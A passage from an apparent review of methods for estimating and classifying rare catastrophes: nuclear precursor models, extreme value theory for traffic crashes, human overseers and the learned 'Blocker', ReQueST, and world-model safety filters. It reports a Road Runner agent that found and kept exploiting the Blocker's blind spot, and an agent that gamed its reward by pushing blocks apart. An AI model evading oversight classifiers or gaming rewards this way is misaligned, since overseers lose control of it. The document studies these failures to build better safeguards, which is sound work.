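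Plant models can omit serious hazards such as fire. In 1975 an engineer at Browns Ferry, using a candle to look for air leaks, set fire to electrical cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling. The NRC gives that event a core damage probability of 0.4, one of the highest on its list. Yet as of 2024, most of its plant models did not include fires inside the plant. Analysts assess these fires separately, often without calculating a probability. The models did not all include earthquakes until 2017, or high winds until 2020, the year of the storm at Duane Arnold.

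Precursors can at least reveal some of these gaps. Sattison argues that the model may be inadequate if engineers cannot map a noteworthy event onto it. Such events were once common. The report for 1990 lists 28 precursors and 53 other events that might have been important but were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information. A classifier trained only on the 28 would have had the same gap, with no sign of it. A sensible training set would also include the 53, labelled as unknown rather than safe.

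### Extending a curve to the point of collision

Road traffic has no comparable list of safeguards, but it has many conflicts that can be measured. With extreme value theory, researchers can measure how close the vehicles came in each conflict, fit a curve to these measurements, and extend the curve to the point where the vehicles touch. *NsBM-GAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with the first concrete model that linked dangerous traffic events to crashes in this way. Jonasson and Rootzén applied extreme value theory to the 100-Car data.

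Suppose a conflict is any encounter in which the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, and let y be how far below that it falls. An encounter that reaches 1.1 seconds has y = 0.4, and a crash has y = 1.5. The *generalised Pareto* formula gives the probability that a conflict goes further than y:

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets how quickly more serious conflicts become rarer, and the shape ξ sets how the curve ends. If ξ is negative, the probability reaches zero at y = σ/|ξ|, and nothing more extreme can happen. A theorem justifies the formula by showing that, for a very wide class of distributions, the values beyond a threshold follow it more and more closely as the threshold becomes more extreme.

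With σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.2, the probability that a conflict ends in a crash is

(1 − 0.2 × 1.5/0.4)⁵ = 0.25⁵ ≈ 1 in 1,000.

The table compares this with two other shapes, using the same scale and 1,000 conflicts.

| Shape ξ | Conflicts below 1.0 s | Conflicts below 0.5 s | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 263 | 56 | 9 (1 in 110) |
| −0.2 | 237 | 31 | 1 (1 in 1,000) |
| −0.3 | 209 | 10 | 0 (impossible) |

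The three roads look similar for times to collision down to one second, where most of the data lie. Yet the first road has nine times as many crashes as the second. On the third, the time to collision can never fall below 0.17 seconds, so the formula implies that crashes are impossible, which is not credible for a real road.

If the formula holds exactly, enough data will distinguish these cases. By the standard large-sample calculation, fitting both numbers to 1,000 conflicts from the middle road would give the crash probability to within about a factor of four either way. Counting crashes would be much less precise, because the same 1,000 conflicts would contain about one crash, and the upper end of the 95% interval around a single observed crash is more than 200 times the lower end. The extrapolation has this advantage only if the curve continues in the same way beyond the most severe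 conflict observed.

Whether that assumption holds depends on the threshold. A loose threshold admits ordinary driving, for which the formula need not hold, while a strict one leaves few conflicts to fit. Fitting the curve again at a stricter threshold helps check the choice. If the formula holds below 1.5 seconds with σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.2, it must also hold below 1.0 second, with the same shape and a scale of 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. A clearly different shape would mean that the first threshold was too loose. The check is weak, however, because only 237 of the 1,000 conflicts remain, which doubles the error in the shape.

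It also cannot detect a change that happens closer to the collision than any of the data. Suppose attentive drivers follow the third row of the table and never crash, but in five of every 1,000 conflicts the driver is not looking, and one of those five ends in a crash. The true rate is then 1 in 1,000. If the crash is not in the sample and the other four conflicts end with ordinary margins, the fitted curve will still give a rate of zero. The 100-Car study gives some reason to worry about this, because its drivers failed to react far more often in crashes than in near-crashes.

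### Neural networks that fit the tail

A classifier needs a crash probability for each situation rather than one for a whole road, so researchers let the curve depend on circumstances such as speed and spacing. A small change in the curve can change the probability a lot. With ξ = −0.2, raising the scale from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the crash probability from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 98. Most earlier models make the curve's parameters a linear function of a few measurements. Chen and colleagues argue that this is too simple when a driver has to watch vehicles in three lanes, so they use a neural network.

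They filmed merging and weaving sections of road in Nanjing from drones for three years and recorded 100 crashes, including the movements of the surrounding vehicles that a dashcam would miss. The network receives the vehicle in question and up to six neighbours, ahead and behind in each lane, together with the relations between them. Training and prediction work as follows:

1. Measure how dangerous the situation is every tenth of a second in the period before each crash.
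2. Divide the measurements into short blocks, keep the most dangerous value from each block, and discard values that fall short of a threshold.
3. Train the network to output the parameters of an extreme value distribution that makes the remaining values as probable as possible. For the highest values in blocks, this is the *generalised extreme value* distribution, a close relative of the Pareto formula.
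4. In use, estimate one distribution for the crash state and one for the non-crash state, and give a warning when the two are far enough apart.

Chen and colleagues trained the network on crashes from the merging sections and tested it on crashes from the weaving sections. They report that it predicted both rear-end and sideswipe crashes more accurately than existing models. In one example crash, the warning came 1.9 seconds before impact, and the network was right at 20 of the 21 time steps in the last two seconds. All 21 steps led up to a crash, so this example doesn't show how often the network would raise a false alarm.

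The method needs far fewer crashes than an ordinary classifier would, and an earlier model of the same kind used only 20, but it still needs some. Songchitruksa and Tarko's approach extrapolates from conflicts to crashes, so it can be used even where no crash has happened, whereas this network is trained on the last seconds before real crashes. That is reasonable for public roads, where other people's accidents supply the data, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe that has never happened.

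Other recent studies use extreme value models to estimate short-term crash risk from recordings made by self-driving cars, including near misses between vehicles and roadside objects (Anis and colleagues, 2025 and 2026, cited in Salah, Li and Wang, 2026, *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*).

Salah and colleagues conclude from their review that no single measure of closeness is valid in every situation. Simple time to collision suits one car following another, but crossing traffic needs a two-dimensional version. Post-encroachment time, another common measure, is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. It is known only after the encounter, so a classifier could train on it as a label but could not use it as an input.

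They also warn that sensors can lose track of a vehicle behind another or confuse two vehicles, which may make the recorded paths too unstable to identify conflicts. Such errors especially affect extreme value estimates, because the smallest readings strongly influence the shape. One false reading of 0.1 seconds would rule out the crash-free curve in the table.

### A model of causes or a smooth curve

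Engineers can use precursor analysis to estimate risk from a single event and identify what that risk depends on. At Duane Arnold, they could see that it depended on the two generators and the portable equipment, and a plant can act on such findings. The method works because the safeguards are separate and engineers know roughly how often most of them fail. It would be very hard to apply to merging traffic, because nobody can list all the ways seven drivers might misjudge one another.

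Extreme value theory doesn't need such a list, but it does need hundreds of comparable events and a quantity that changes smoothly as a situation goes from safe to disastrous. A reactor has no obvious quantity like this. At Duane Arnold, the water stayed above the fuel and both generators ran throughout, so measurements of the core would have shown little sign that the storm was one of the two most dangerous events of the decade. The robot holding a porcelain cup presents the same problem, since the cup is safe until the gripper opens. Engineers could still use an event tree to estimate the risk of dropping the cup if they knew how often grippers fail.

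Neither method suits deliberate attacks, and the NRC excludes security events from its precursor programme. An attacker can choose the combination of failures that defeats the safeguards, so the usual failure probabilities no longer apply. Extrapolating from a series of harmless probes also may not predict a successful attack.

The same is true of many mistakes by a programming agent. A command that deletes the wrong database may differ by one word from a harmless one, so engineers have no shrinking margin to measure. The cause lies somewhere in a neural network's weights, and nobody has a fault tree for them. Engineers can still analyse the safeguards around the agent, such as backups and access limits, but they have no established failure rate to put at the first branch.

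## Human labels on hypothetical states

A person who reads a command before it runs can often see that it would delete the wrong database, without checking a list of safeguards or measuring a shrinking safety margin. If people can recognise a catastrophe before it happens, their judgements can supply the positive examples that a classifier needs. Researchers have collected such judgements by having someone stop an agent whenever it attempts something catastrophic, and by asking people to label computer-generated scenes.

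### An overseer and a Blocker

Saunders and colleagues put a person between an Atari agent and its game. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the overseer looks at the screen. If the action would be catastrophic, the overseer sends the game a safe action instead, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The computer stores every state and proposed action, along with whether the overseer blocked it.
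3. After about four and a half hours, a neural network that the researchers call the Blocker learns to imitate the overseer's decisions.
4. The Blocker takes over from the overseer and checks every action from then on, while the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours.

The Blocker is a catastrophe classifier whose positive examples are all attempts. In each, the agent reached the state and proposed the action, but the overseer predicted the bad outcome rather than observing it. The researchers slowed the game down so that the overseer could keep up, but traffic on a real road can't be slowed down for this purpose.

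In Pong, the catastrophe was again entering the forbidden zone. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at aliens from behind protective barriers, it was hitting those barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, it was losing a life on the first level. Agents without an overseer caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the Blocker in place, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by agents it had not trained on, including one the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the zone.

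Results were worse in Road Runner. If the bird dies at the right moment, it has to repeat part of the first level, where an unskilled agent earns more points than on the second. The agent therefore gained from any death that the Blocker failed to prevent. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote. The Blocker failed to block this, presumably because the top of the screen looks different from the rest, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

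Anyone watching would have seen the coyote coming, so the weak point was the network's imitation of human judgement. Mistakes in the labels were also partly to blame. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the network. The death rate fell from 2 per 1,000 frames to 1 per 10,000, compared with 5 per 1,000 without oversight. The lower rate still means about 100 deaths per million frames.

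A classifier with a small blind spot can do well as long as nothing steers the agent towards that spot. The Road Runner agent tried actions partly at random and repeated whatever earned reward, so once it found the blind spot, it kept going back. A good score on a fixed set of test examples is therefore not enough to show that a classifier can reliably restrain a learning agent.

### What the labels cost

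Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the time a person must spend watching:

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes that the classifier needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so

C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

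ρ was so low because the untrained agent often entered the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay out, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, the overseer would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days, to teach the network the zone's boundary.

Other games would take longer to watch. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a large building and can die by walking off ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that have ledges, which would take at least a year to watch.

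People cannot judge an observation in much less than a tenth of a second, and a classifier needs a reasonable number of examples, so the best hope is to reduce ρ. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early in training, and letting the overseer take breaks while the agent is far from danger. But breaks require a program that decides when to call the overseer back. That program must never miss a new danger, so it would already have to be a good catastrophe classifier.

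A person can label recorded failures quickly. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes 1,300 recorded runs on real robot hardware. One researcher labelled them all by marking the frame at which each failure began, so earlier frames counted as safe and later ones as unsafe. This took about two and a half hours, or seven seconds per run. Most of the human time in Saunders and colleagues' formula is spent waiting for something dangerous to judge.

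### Composing the scenes to be judged

Nobody has to wait if a computer composes the dangerous scenes. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method of this kind called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It starts from a generative model, which learns from recordings of an environment and can then invent new sequences of states and actions and estimate how probable each one is. The rest is a loop:

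1. The program composes a sequence and shows it to a user.
2. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. Four neural networks train on the labels so far. Their average prediction becomes a reward model, which gives any step a reward, for example 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe.
4. The program composes new sequences with the help of the updated networks, and the loop continues until the user is satisfied with the predictions.

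The finished agent uses the generative model to predict where different actions would lead, then picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

To compose a sequence τ, the program searches for the one that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) measures how informative the user's labels would be, p(τ) is the sequence's probability according to the generative model, and λ is the weight given to realism. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J and compose a separate query with each.

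| J is highest for sequences that | What the user's labels add |
|---|---|
| the four networks disagree about | answers where the reward model is unsure |
| the networks rate as very good | corrections where the reward model is wrongly enthusiastic |
| the networks rate as very bad | more examples of danger, which recordings seldom contain |
| differ most from those already labelled | coverage of unexplored behaviour |

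A small example with invented numbers shows what λ does. Suppose the program is choosing among three driving scenes.

| Scene | J | log p | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Car spins off the road at a bend | 0.6 | −2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| Car drives into a blank void | 0.9 | −10 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −9.1 |

If λ, the weight on realism, is zero, the program shows the void, which no user can judge sensibly. Setting it too high makes the program show ordinary driving, from which it learns little. The middle setting picks the useful scene. But p comes from the recordings, so it is low for any kind of crash they don't contain, even a realistic one, and raising λ to keep out nonsense keeps out those crashes too.

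Reddy and colleagues got their most impressive result in a simple navigation task, where a point has to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. In training, the point starts in the corner far from the trap. In the test, it starts in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. Agents trained on labels for real movements never learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

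This test leaves out most of the difficulty. A state is a pair of coordinates. Reddy and colleagues wrote the model of movement by hand and set λ to zero, so the search could request a label for any point, including points the agent could not have reached in one move. The "user" was a program that checked whether the point lay inside the trap. The result shows that a search can find a danger the agent has never encountered, provided that someone can answer questions about any state.

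The Car Racing video game, where each state is a picture, was a harder test, though the users were again simulated. Queries about very bad sequences mattered most, because the car rarely leaves the road unless the program searches for sequences in which it does. The program's first sequences were incomprehensible even with a large λ, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each sequence from a real picture and let the generative model predict the rest.

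When the agent started the navigation test from the same corner as in training, labelling invented scenes with ReQueST worked no better than labelling real behaviour. ReQueST's advantage comes from preparing the agent for situations that the training environment doesn't produce, such as catastrophes.

The generative model must still be trained on recordings. Reddy and colleagues collected theirs from an agent acting at random, which may itself lead to unsafe states. They argue that one model can serve many later tasks, so these visits need not be repeated for each task. That argument is reasonable for a game but not for an outcome that must never happen. They also suggest using recordings of safe experts or of past failures.

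### Apples near a cliff edge

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with real people and recordings of behavior that was meant to be safe. Their agent moves around a 3D platform with a first-person view and tries to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In the main test, the platform has no walls, so the agent can fall off.

Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the platform and produced 15,000 recordings. They were told to go everywhere and do everything except fall. The researchers used these recordings to train a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see next if it takes given actions. Labelling took only another 10 hours. A contractor watched short clips generated by the model and drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve was supposed to rise as the agent approached an apple and drop straight to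 the minimum when the agent got too close to the edge.

Of the 700 clips, 500 came from random actions. For the other 200, the program searched for actions whose results the reward model rated very high or very low. The search was needed because rare events are also rare in clips imagined from random actions. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, and an agent trained on simple labels (good, unsafe or neutral) instead of curves barely managed to eat one apple consistently.

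The full method produced 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than standard reinforcement learning, and all of them were contractors' mistakes during exploration. The resulting agent ate two apples on average. The standard agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to.

Some contractors had fallen off, so the world model had been trained on a few falls. Rahtz and colleagues therefore removed every recording that contained an unsafe event, trained a new world model, collected new curves for its clips and repeated the test. The agent was about as safe as before. This is good evidence that people can teach an agent to avoid a catastrophe that never appears in its recordings.

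The method did not need anyone to judge an imagined fall, though. The contractors gave the lowest score to any moment when the agent was too close to the edge, and safe recordings contain plenty of views of the edge from nearby. The reward model could therefore learn to penalize getting too close without any examples of falls. This works well for dangers that are visible on approach, but much less well for those that give little visible warning, such as a robot's gripper breaking a porcelain cup.

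The test also didn't fully match real-world conditions. Rahtz and colleagues found that a reward model's score on held-out labels predicted the agent's performance rather poorly, so they chose the reward model's settings by trying out agents in the "real" arena. They acknowledge that nobody could do this where a fall would have real consequences.

### Driving inside the world model

Searching for informative clips takes a lot of computing. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) reran ReQueST on Car Racing with a real user, who waited over three minutes for each 50-step clip. The best version needed 75 clips, or about four hours of waiting. In their own method, DROPJ, the user drives the car inside the world model with the arrow keys, deliberately driving both on and off the road. Five minutes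 of driving gave more varied clips than the search did.

More varied clips did not make the car safer. When Kazantzidis and colleagues used the same good, unsafe and neutral labels for both sets of clips, the agent that learned from the user's driving left the road about as often, though there was weak evidence that it covered more track (p = 0.06). Changing the question did help. In DROPJ, the user sees two clips and says whether each is safe. If only one is safe, that clip is preferred, with full weight. If both are safe, the user says which is better, and that answer counts for less. An agent trained on 500 such comparisons slowed down for bends and stayed on the road almost all the time, but covered somewhat less distance.

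Kazantzidis and colleagues built their world model from recordings that included some driving on the grass. They recommend adding past failures or controlled ones, such as a vehicle stopping gently against a foam barrier. This seems to conflict with the finding by Rahtz and colleagues that safe recordings suffice. The difference is probably because a user who drives onto the grass needs a simulator that can show what happens there, whereas a labeller can mark the edge of a platform as too close without seeing what happens beyond it.

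### Reading an imagined scene

People can label an imagined scene correctly only if they can tell what is happening in it. In the clips by Rahtz and colleagues, apples sometimes appeared and disappeared, and long clips could turn into a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to draw a score of 0 when a clip became too blurry to follow. But 0 was also the score for a view with no apple and no danger, so the reward model learned to treat an unreadable scene as an ordinary one. For a catastrophe classifier, it would be better to leave such scenes out or mark them as unknown, as one should with nuclear events that nobody could analyse.

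Kazantzidis and colleagues let users skip a comparison and had a second person label the same 600 pairs of clips. The results give some idea of how often people can interpret such scenes.

| Pairs of clips | Number | Both gave the same answer | One answered, one skipped | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one clip unsafe | 325 | 287 | 32 | 6 |
| Both clips safe | 103 | 75 | 6 | 22 |
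| Skipped by both people | 172 | – | – | – |

The two people disagreed on 6 of the 293 pairs (2%) that both had answered and where safety was at stake. That is encouraging, because when the researchers deliberately falsified answers about unsafe clips, training still worked fairly well with up to 10% of those answers wrong and failed at about 15%.

At least one person skipped 210 of the 600 pairs (35%). Some of these clips contained errors by the world model. Others were debatable, such as when the car veered slightly towards the grass and quickly corrected. The debatable clips matter because they show the boundary between safe and unsafe driving. The second person labeled most of them safe, whereas the first had skipped them or labeled them unsafe, and the agent trained on the second person's labels drove close to the grass slightly more often.

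Researchers who build safety tests often discard the cases on which raters disagree. For *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), raters watched videos and marked the last moment a humanoid robot could have prevented an injury. The final test includes only the 287 scenarios for which the raters' times had a standard deviation below one second. This makes the test fair, but a classifier trained on labels selected this way would have few examples in which it is hard to tell when it becomes too late to intervene.

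People can miss small physical events even in sharp video. *SafeStage* (2026) compares human labels with automatic ones on 240 rendered videos of simulated robots handling objects. Measured against the human labels, the automatic evaluators had a precision of 95.81% and a recall of 98.77%. These figures correspond to 160 videos that both called unsafe, 7 that only the evaluators called unsafe, and 2 that only the people did. The evaluators may have been right in some of those 7 cases, since *SafeStage* warns that brief contacts and small clearance violations are hard to see in rendered video. It therefore treats the human labels as a consistency check rather than as ground truth.

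A badly made scene can also look dangerous when nothing dangerous was intended. In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) had ten people rate driving videos from several world models on a scale from 1 to 10. The 26,808 ratings took more than 930 hours. One of the criteria was behavioural safety, with low marks for sudden collisions and unrealistic crossings. The best model averaged 2.59 on it, and the models scored about as low on realism.

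The cars probably swerved or collided because the models could not keep objects solid and steady from one frame to the next, not because the models had learned to drive that recklessly from their recordings. Liang and colleagues trained a vision-language model to imitate the ratings, which is useful for comparing world models. But a catastrophe classifier trained on the safety ratings might learn to detect these visual errors instead of catastrophes.

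### Scenes that come with their labels

Some recent projects need fewer human judgements because they deliberately add danger to the scene. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) starts from about 90,000 real videos of robot arms. An image model adds a dangerous object, such as a knife, next to a person or a hand in the first frame, and a video model generates what follows. The researchers know the scene is meant to be dangerous, so they only inspect sample frames to check that the object, robot and person look consistent throughout.

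*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) does something similar with text. It uses a language model to turn descriptions of injuries from about 100 American hospitals into situations with safe and unsafe actions. The model then adds a detail meant to reverse the right answer. To give an invented example, handing someone a glass of water is normally safe, but not if they are about to have an operation under anaesthetic. This produces pairs of cases on either side of the line between safe and unsafe, much as ReQueST requests labels for cases on which its networks disagree. But the language model supplies both the detail and the reversed answer, so any errors it makes about what is dangerous go straight into the labels.

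In *SafeGen* (2026), people judge the generated scenes but a model writes the labels. Thirty licensed drivers experienced generated encounters with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users in a driving simulator with a 210-degree screen, and consistently found the encounters plausible and threatening. Training on the model-labelled scenes raised a driving model's average accuracy on real-world data by 15.9%. The drivers' reactions are good evidence that the scenes feel real, but frightened drivers are not well placed to judge whether a collision would actually have followed.

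### Dangers that look harmless

Rahtz and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that people can recognise danger in current tasks. They doubt that this will hold for future AI systems, which might interfere with their own rewards in ways that people cannot detect. Christiano's judge faces the same difficulty. Reddy and colleagues add that slower harms may also be hard to recognise. For example, a user may be unable to tell from a sequence of events whether a long course of drug treatment or the running of a city's public transport is going well.

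Having more people label each scene helps catch careless mistakes, but not dangers that the clip doesn't show. Suppose two people each overlook 5% of dangerous clips. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook the same clip only 0.25% of the time. If instead the danger isn't visible in the same 5% of dangerous clips, both people will call those clips safe and never disagree about them. We therefore can't use the 2% disagreement that Kazantzidis and colleagues measured to estimate how many dangers neither person could see.

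The experiments so far hardly test the assumption, because the researchers told the labellers what to look for or did the labelling themselves. For example, in a second test, Rahtz and colleagues added two red blocks to the arena, and the distance between the blocks determined a standard agent's reward. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because the contractors had given the lowest score to any clip in which it came too close to a block.

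In those clips, an agent walks up to a red block on an empty platform and perhaps nudges it, which does not look dangerous. The contractors knew it was bad because the researchers, who had built the blocks and knew what they did, told them so in the instructions. Without that knowledge, the researchers would have had the contractors score the same clips by the distance to the nearest apple.

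## Failures imagined by learned world models

With a world model, people only need to recognise harm, such as sweets spilled on a table, without knowing in advance which situations lead to it. A program works backwards through the model's predictions to find the earlier states from which no action can prevent the harm. However, a model trained on recordings without failures may predict a safe outcome where a real robot would fail.

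### Working backwards from a spill

The world models in this work have two parts. An *encoder* compresses the current camera images and other sensor readings into a list of numbers called the *latent state*, z. A *transition model* takes z and an action and predicts the next latent state. A program can feed each prediction back into the transition model to predict the results of a long series of actions without moving the robot. A hand-built simulator does the same with equations, but nobody has good equations for how an object like a floppy bag of sweets moves.

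Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, add a failure classifier ℓ(z). This is a small network that learns from labelled images to output a positive number when a state looks safe and a negative one when the failure is visible. On its own it gives a warning too late, because by then the sweets are on the table. The researchers therefore compute a *safety value* V(z), which is negative if the robot is bound to fail whatever it does. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation,

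V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over the available actions. In words, a state is only as safe as it looks now or as the best state the robot can reach next, whichever is worse. Good steps cannot make up for a bad one, as they can in a sum of rewards, because a single unavoidable failure decides the value.

Suppose a robot holds an open bag by its closed end, and the bag is level, tipping or spilled. From "level", the robot can hold still, which keeps the bag level, or pull up, which tips it. From "tipping", every action leads to "spilled", which is permanent. The classifier gives 1 to the first two states, since no sweets have fallen out yet, and −1 to the third. Working backwards,

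V(spilled) = min{−1, −1} = −1,
V(tipping) = min{1, −1} = −1.

For the level bag, the equation leaves the answer open, because holding still leads back to the same state and any value from −1 to 1 fits. Nakamura and colleagues use a version with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which has only one solution:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}.

With γ = 0.9, V(level) = 0.1 + 0.9V(level), so V(level) = 1, while V(tipping) = 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

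The safety filter predicts the state each proposed action would lead to and allows the action if the value of that state is above a small threshold. Otherwise the robot takes the action with the highest predicted value. In the example, the filter blocks the pull and holds the bag still, although nobody labelled "tipping" as unsafe.

There are far too many real latent states to compute V for each one separately, since each state in the simulated tasks consists of 544 numbers. The researchers instead train a network to estimate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. In the simplest task, each practice run starts from a recorded image and lasts only 25 steps, because longer chains of predictions drift away from anything in the recordings.

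### Staged spills

Nakamura and colleagues ran their main test with a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. Of the 1,300 recordings, 1,000 show random movements, 150 show the robot picking up the bag without spilling any, and 150 show it spilling sweets on the table. The training set therefore contained at least 150 staged failures.

The researchers tested the filter on a careless policy, which they had trained on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag that the demonstrator could lift by the wrong end without spilling anything. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 with it. In three of those 4 runs, it lost a single sweet. The filter also did not interfere with a careful policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it.

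In a simulated task, the robot had to lift a block from between two others, which it could touch and tilt but not knock over. In one failed run, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the safety value had already turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a block fell from 36% to 20%.

The Skittles filter also worked with bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from stiffer bags of M&M's, though with one of these it began to intervene too late. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the transition model had learned only how Skittles bags move. They also state that a world model needs some unsafe data to predict unsafe outcomes. Staging 150 spills is cheap, but for a real catastrophe someone would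 have to find a harmless stand-in, like the plastic cup.

### The car that jumped to safety

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows what can happen when a world model is trained without examples of a failure. The simulated car must stay out of a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the training recordings never show it entering the rectangle. When the researchers had the world model predict a drive into the rectangle, the car in the predicted images jumped back out to a safe place. World models tend to predict states like those in their training recordings, even after actions that the recordings don't cover.

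The safety Bellman equation passes such an error backwards to earlier states. If the world model in the Skittles example had no recordings of spills, it might predict that a tipping bag becomes level again. V(tipping) would then be 1, and the filter would allow the pull. Gaps in the data can also make the filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a car's world model on recordings without right turns, the filter rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

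Seo and colleagues' remedy is to treat any move that the model cannot reliably predict as a failure. They train an ensemble of five or ten extra networks, which start from different random weights, to predict the next latent state. The networks usually agree about familiar moves and disagree about unfamiliar ones. If u is their disagreement and ε a threshold, the classifier's output becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

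where κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the failure is visible or the disagreement is too large, and the safety value then follows as before. The researchers set ε by conformal prediction, which uses held-out recordings to choose a threshold that familiar moves rarely exceed. This limits false alarms on familiar moves, but it does not guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of dangerous ones.

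The ensemble has to evaluate the move rather than the state it leads to, because the state after an escape invented by the world model looks normal. In a test with 1,000 recordings that never entered the forbidden zone, the ensemble's filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. A filter that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar caught 56% of the unsafe states. Raising the threshold of the ensemble's filter by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it caught from 95% to 43%.

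Seo and colleagues then simulated a robot that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The full training set had 3,000 recordings, some of them failures. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs with each filter.

| What the filter counts as failure | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 58% | 1% |
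| Unfamiliar moves (trained on successes only) | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| Failures like those recorded | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Both | 20% | 72% | 8% |

Avoiding unfamiliar situations worked about as well here as learning from recorded failures. Combining them worked better than either, though one run in five still failed. In a test on a real robot playing Jenga, where 90 of the 720 training recordings showed a failure, the combined filter prevented more collapses than the version without the ensemble.

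### Why safe recordings were enough on the platform

Rahtz and colleagues did not need recorded falls because their contractors labelled the approach to the edge, which safe recordings contain. In Seo and colleagues' example, the failure lay inside a region absent from the recordings.

In the Bellman equation, if somebody labels the tipping bag as unsafe, ℓ(tipping) is −1, and the minimum keeps V(tipping) at or below −1, no matter what the model predicts next. It therefore does no harm if the model wrongly predicts an escape from a labelled state. Rahtz and colleagues' agent instead compared 128 random paths by their total predicted reward. Falsely predicted apples beyond the edge could in principle have outweighed the penalty, although every path over the edge first had to cross the penalised strip.

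This also requires good recordings of the approach to the danger. The contractors' 10 million frames gave the world model plenty of data about the area near the edge. If the contractors had stayed in the middle of the platform, the model might have predicted the penalised strip as badly as Seo and colleagues' model predicted the purple rectangle.

Labelling the approach to a failure takes knowledge that the safety Bellman equation was supposed to make unnecessary. Anyone can see that a cliff edge is dangerous, but few people could say exactly how sharply one can pull on a bag of sweets before the sweets spill, so the staged spills are more useful in that case.

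### A photograph as the constraint

The filters described so far use a fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a new one after training by supplying a picture of the state to avoid. For example, a user can give a sweeping robot a photograph of chocolates in one corner of a table so that it keeps them out of that corner.

Their method replaces the failure classifier with a measure of similarity:

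1. Train a small network, the projector, to place latent states close together if they are similar in the respect that matters, such as where the chocolates are.
2. Choose how similar a state must be to the picture to count as a failure, using pairs of images that people have marked as showing the same failure or not.
3. Train the safety value with a randomly chosen recorded image as the forbidden state each time, so that it learns to handle any of them.

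In a simulated car task, a filter trained this way on 4,000 recordings kept the car safe for 92% of the starting points where that was possible, compared with 91% for a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. Without the projector, the filter rated 48% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 8% with it. On the real sweeping robot, the new filter also recognised a forbidden area between two others. Three separate filters, each trained for one area, all missed it.

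This provides useful positive examples when the forbidden state is harmless during training. For example, researchers can leave chocolates in a corner of the laboratory even if that corner will later hold something the chocolates must not touch. But Agrawal and colleagues assume that the picture shows something from the world model's training recordings, so a photograph of a shattered cup would be of little use to a model trained without recordings of broken cups.

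### When all the predictors make the same mistake

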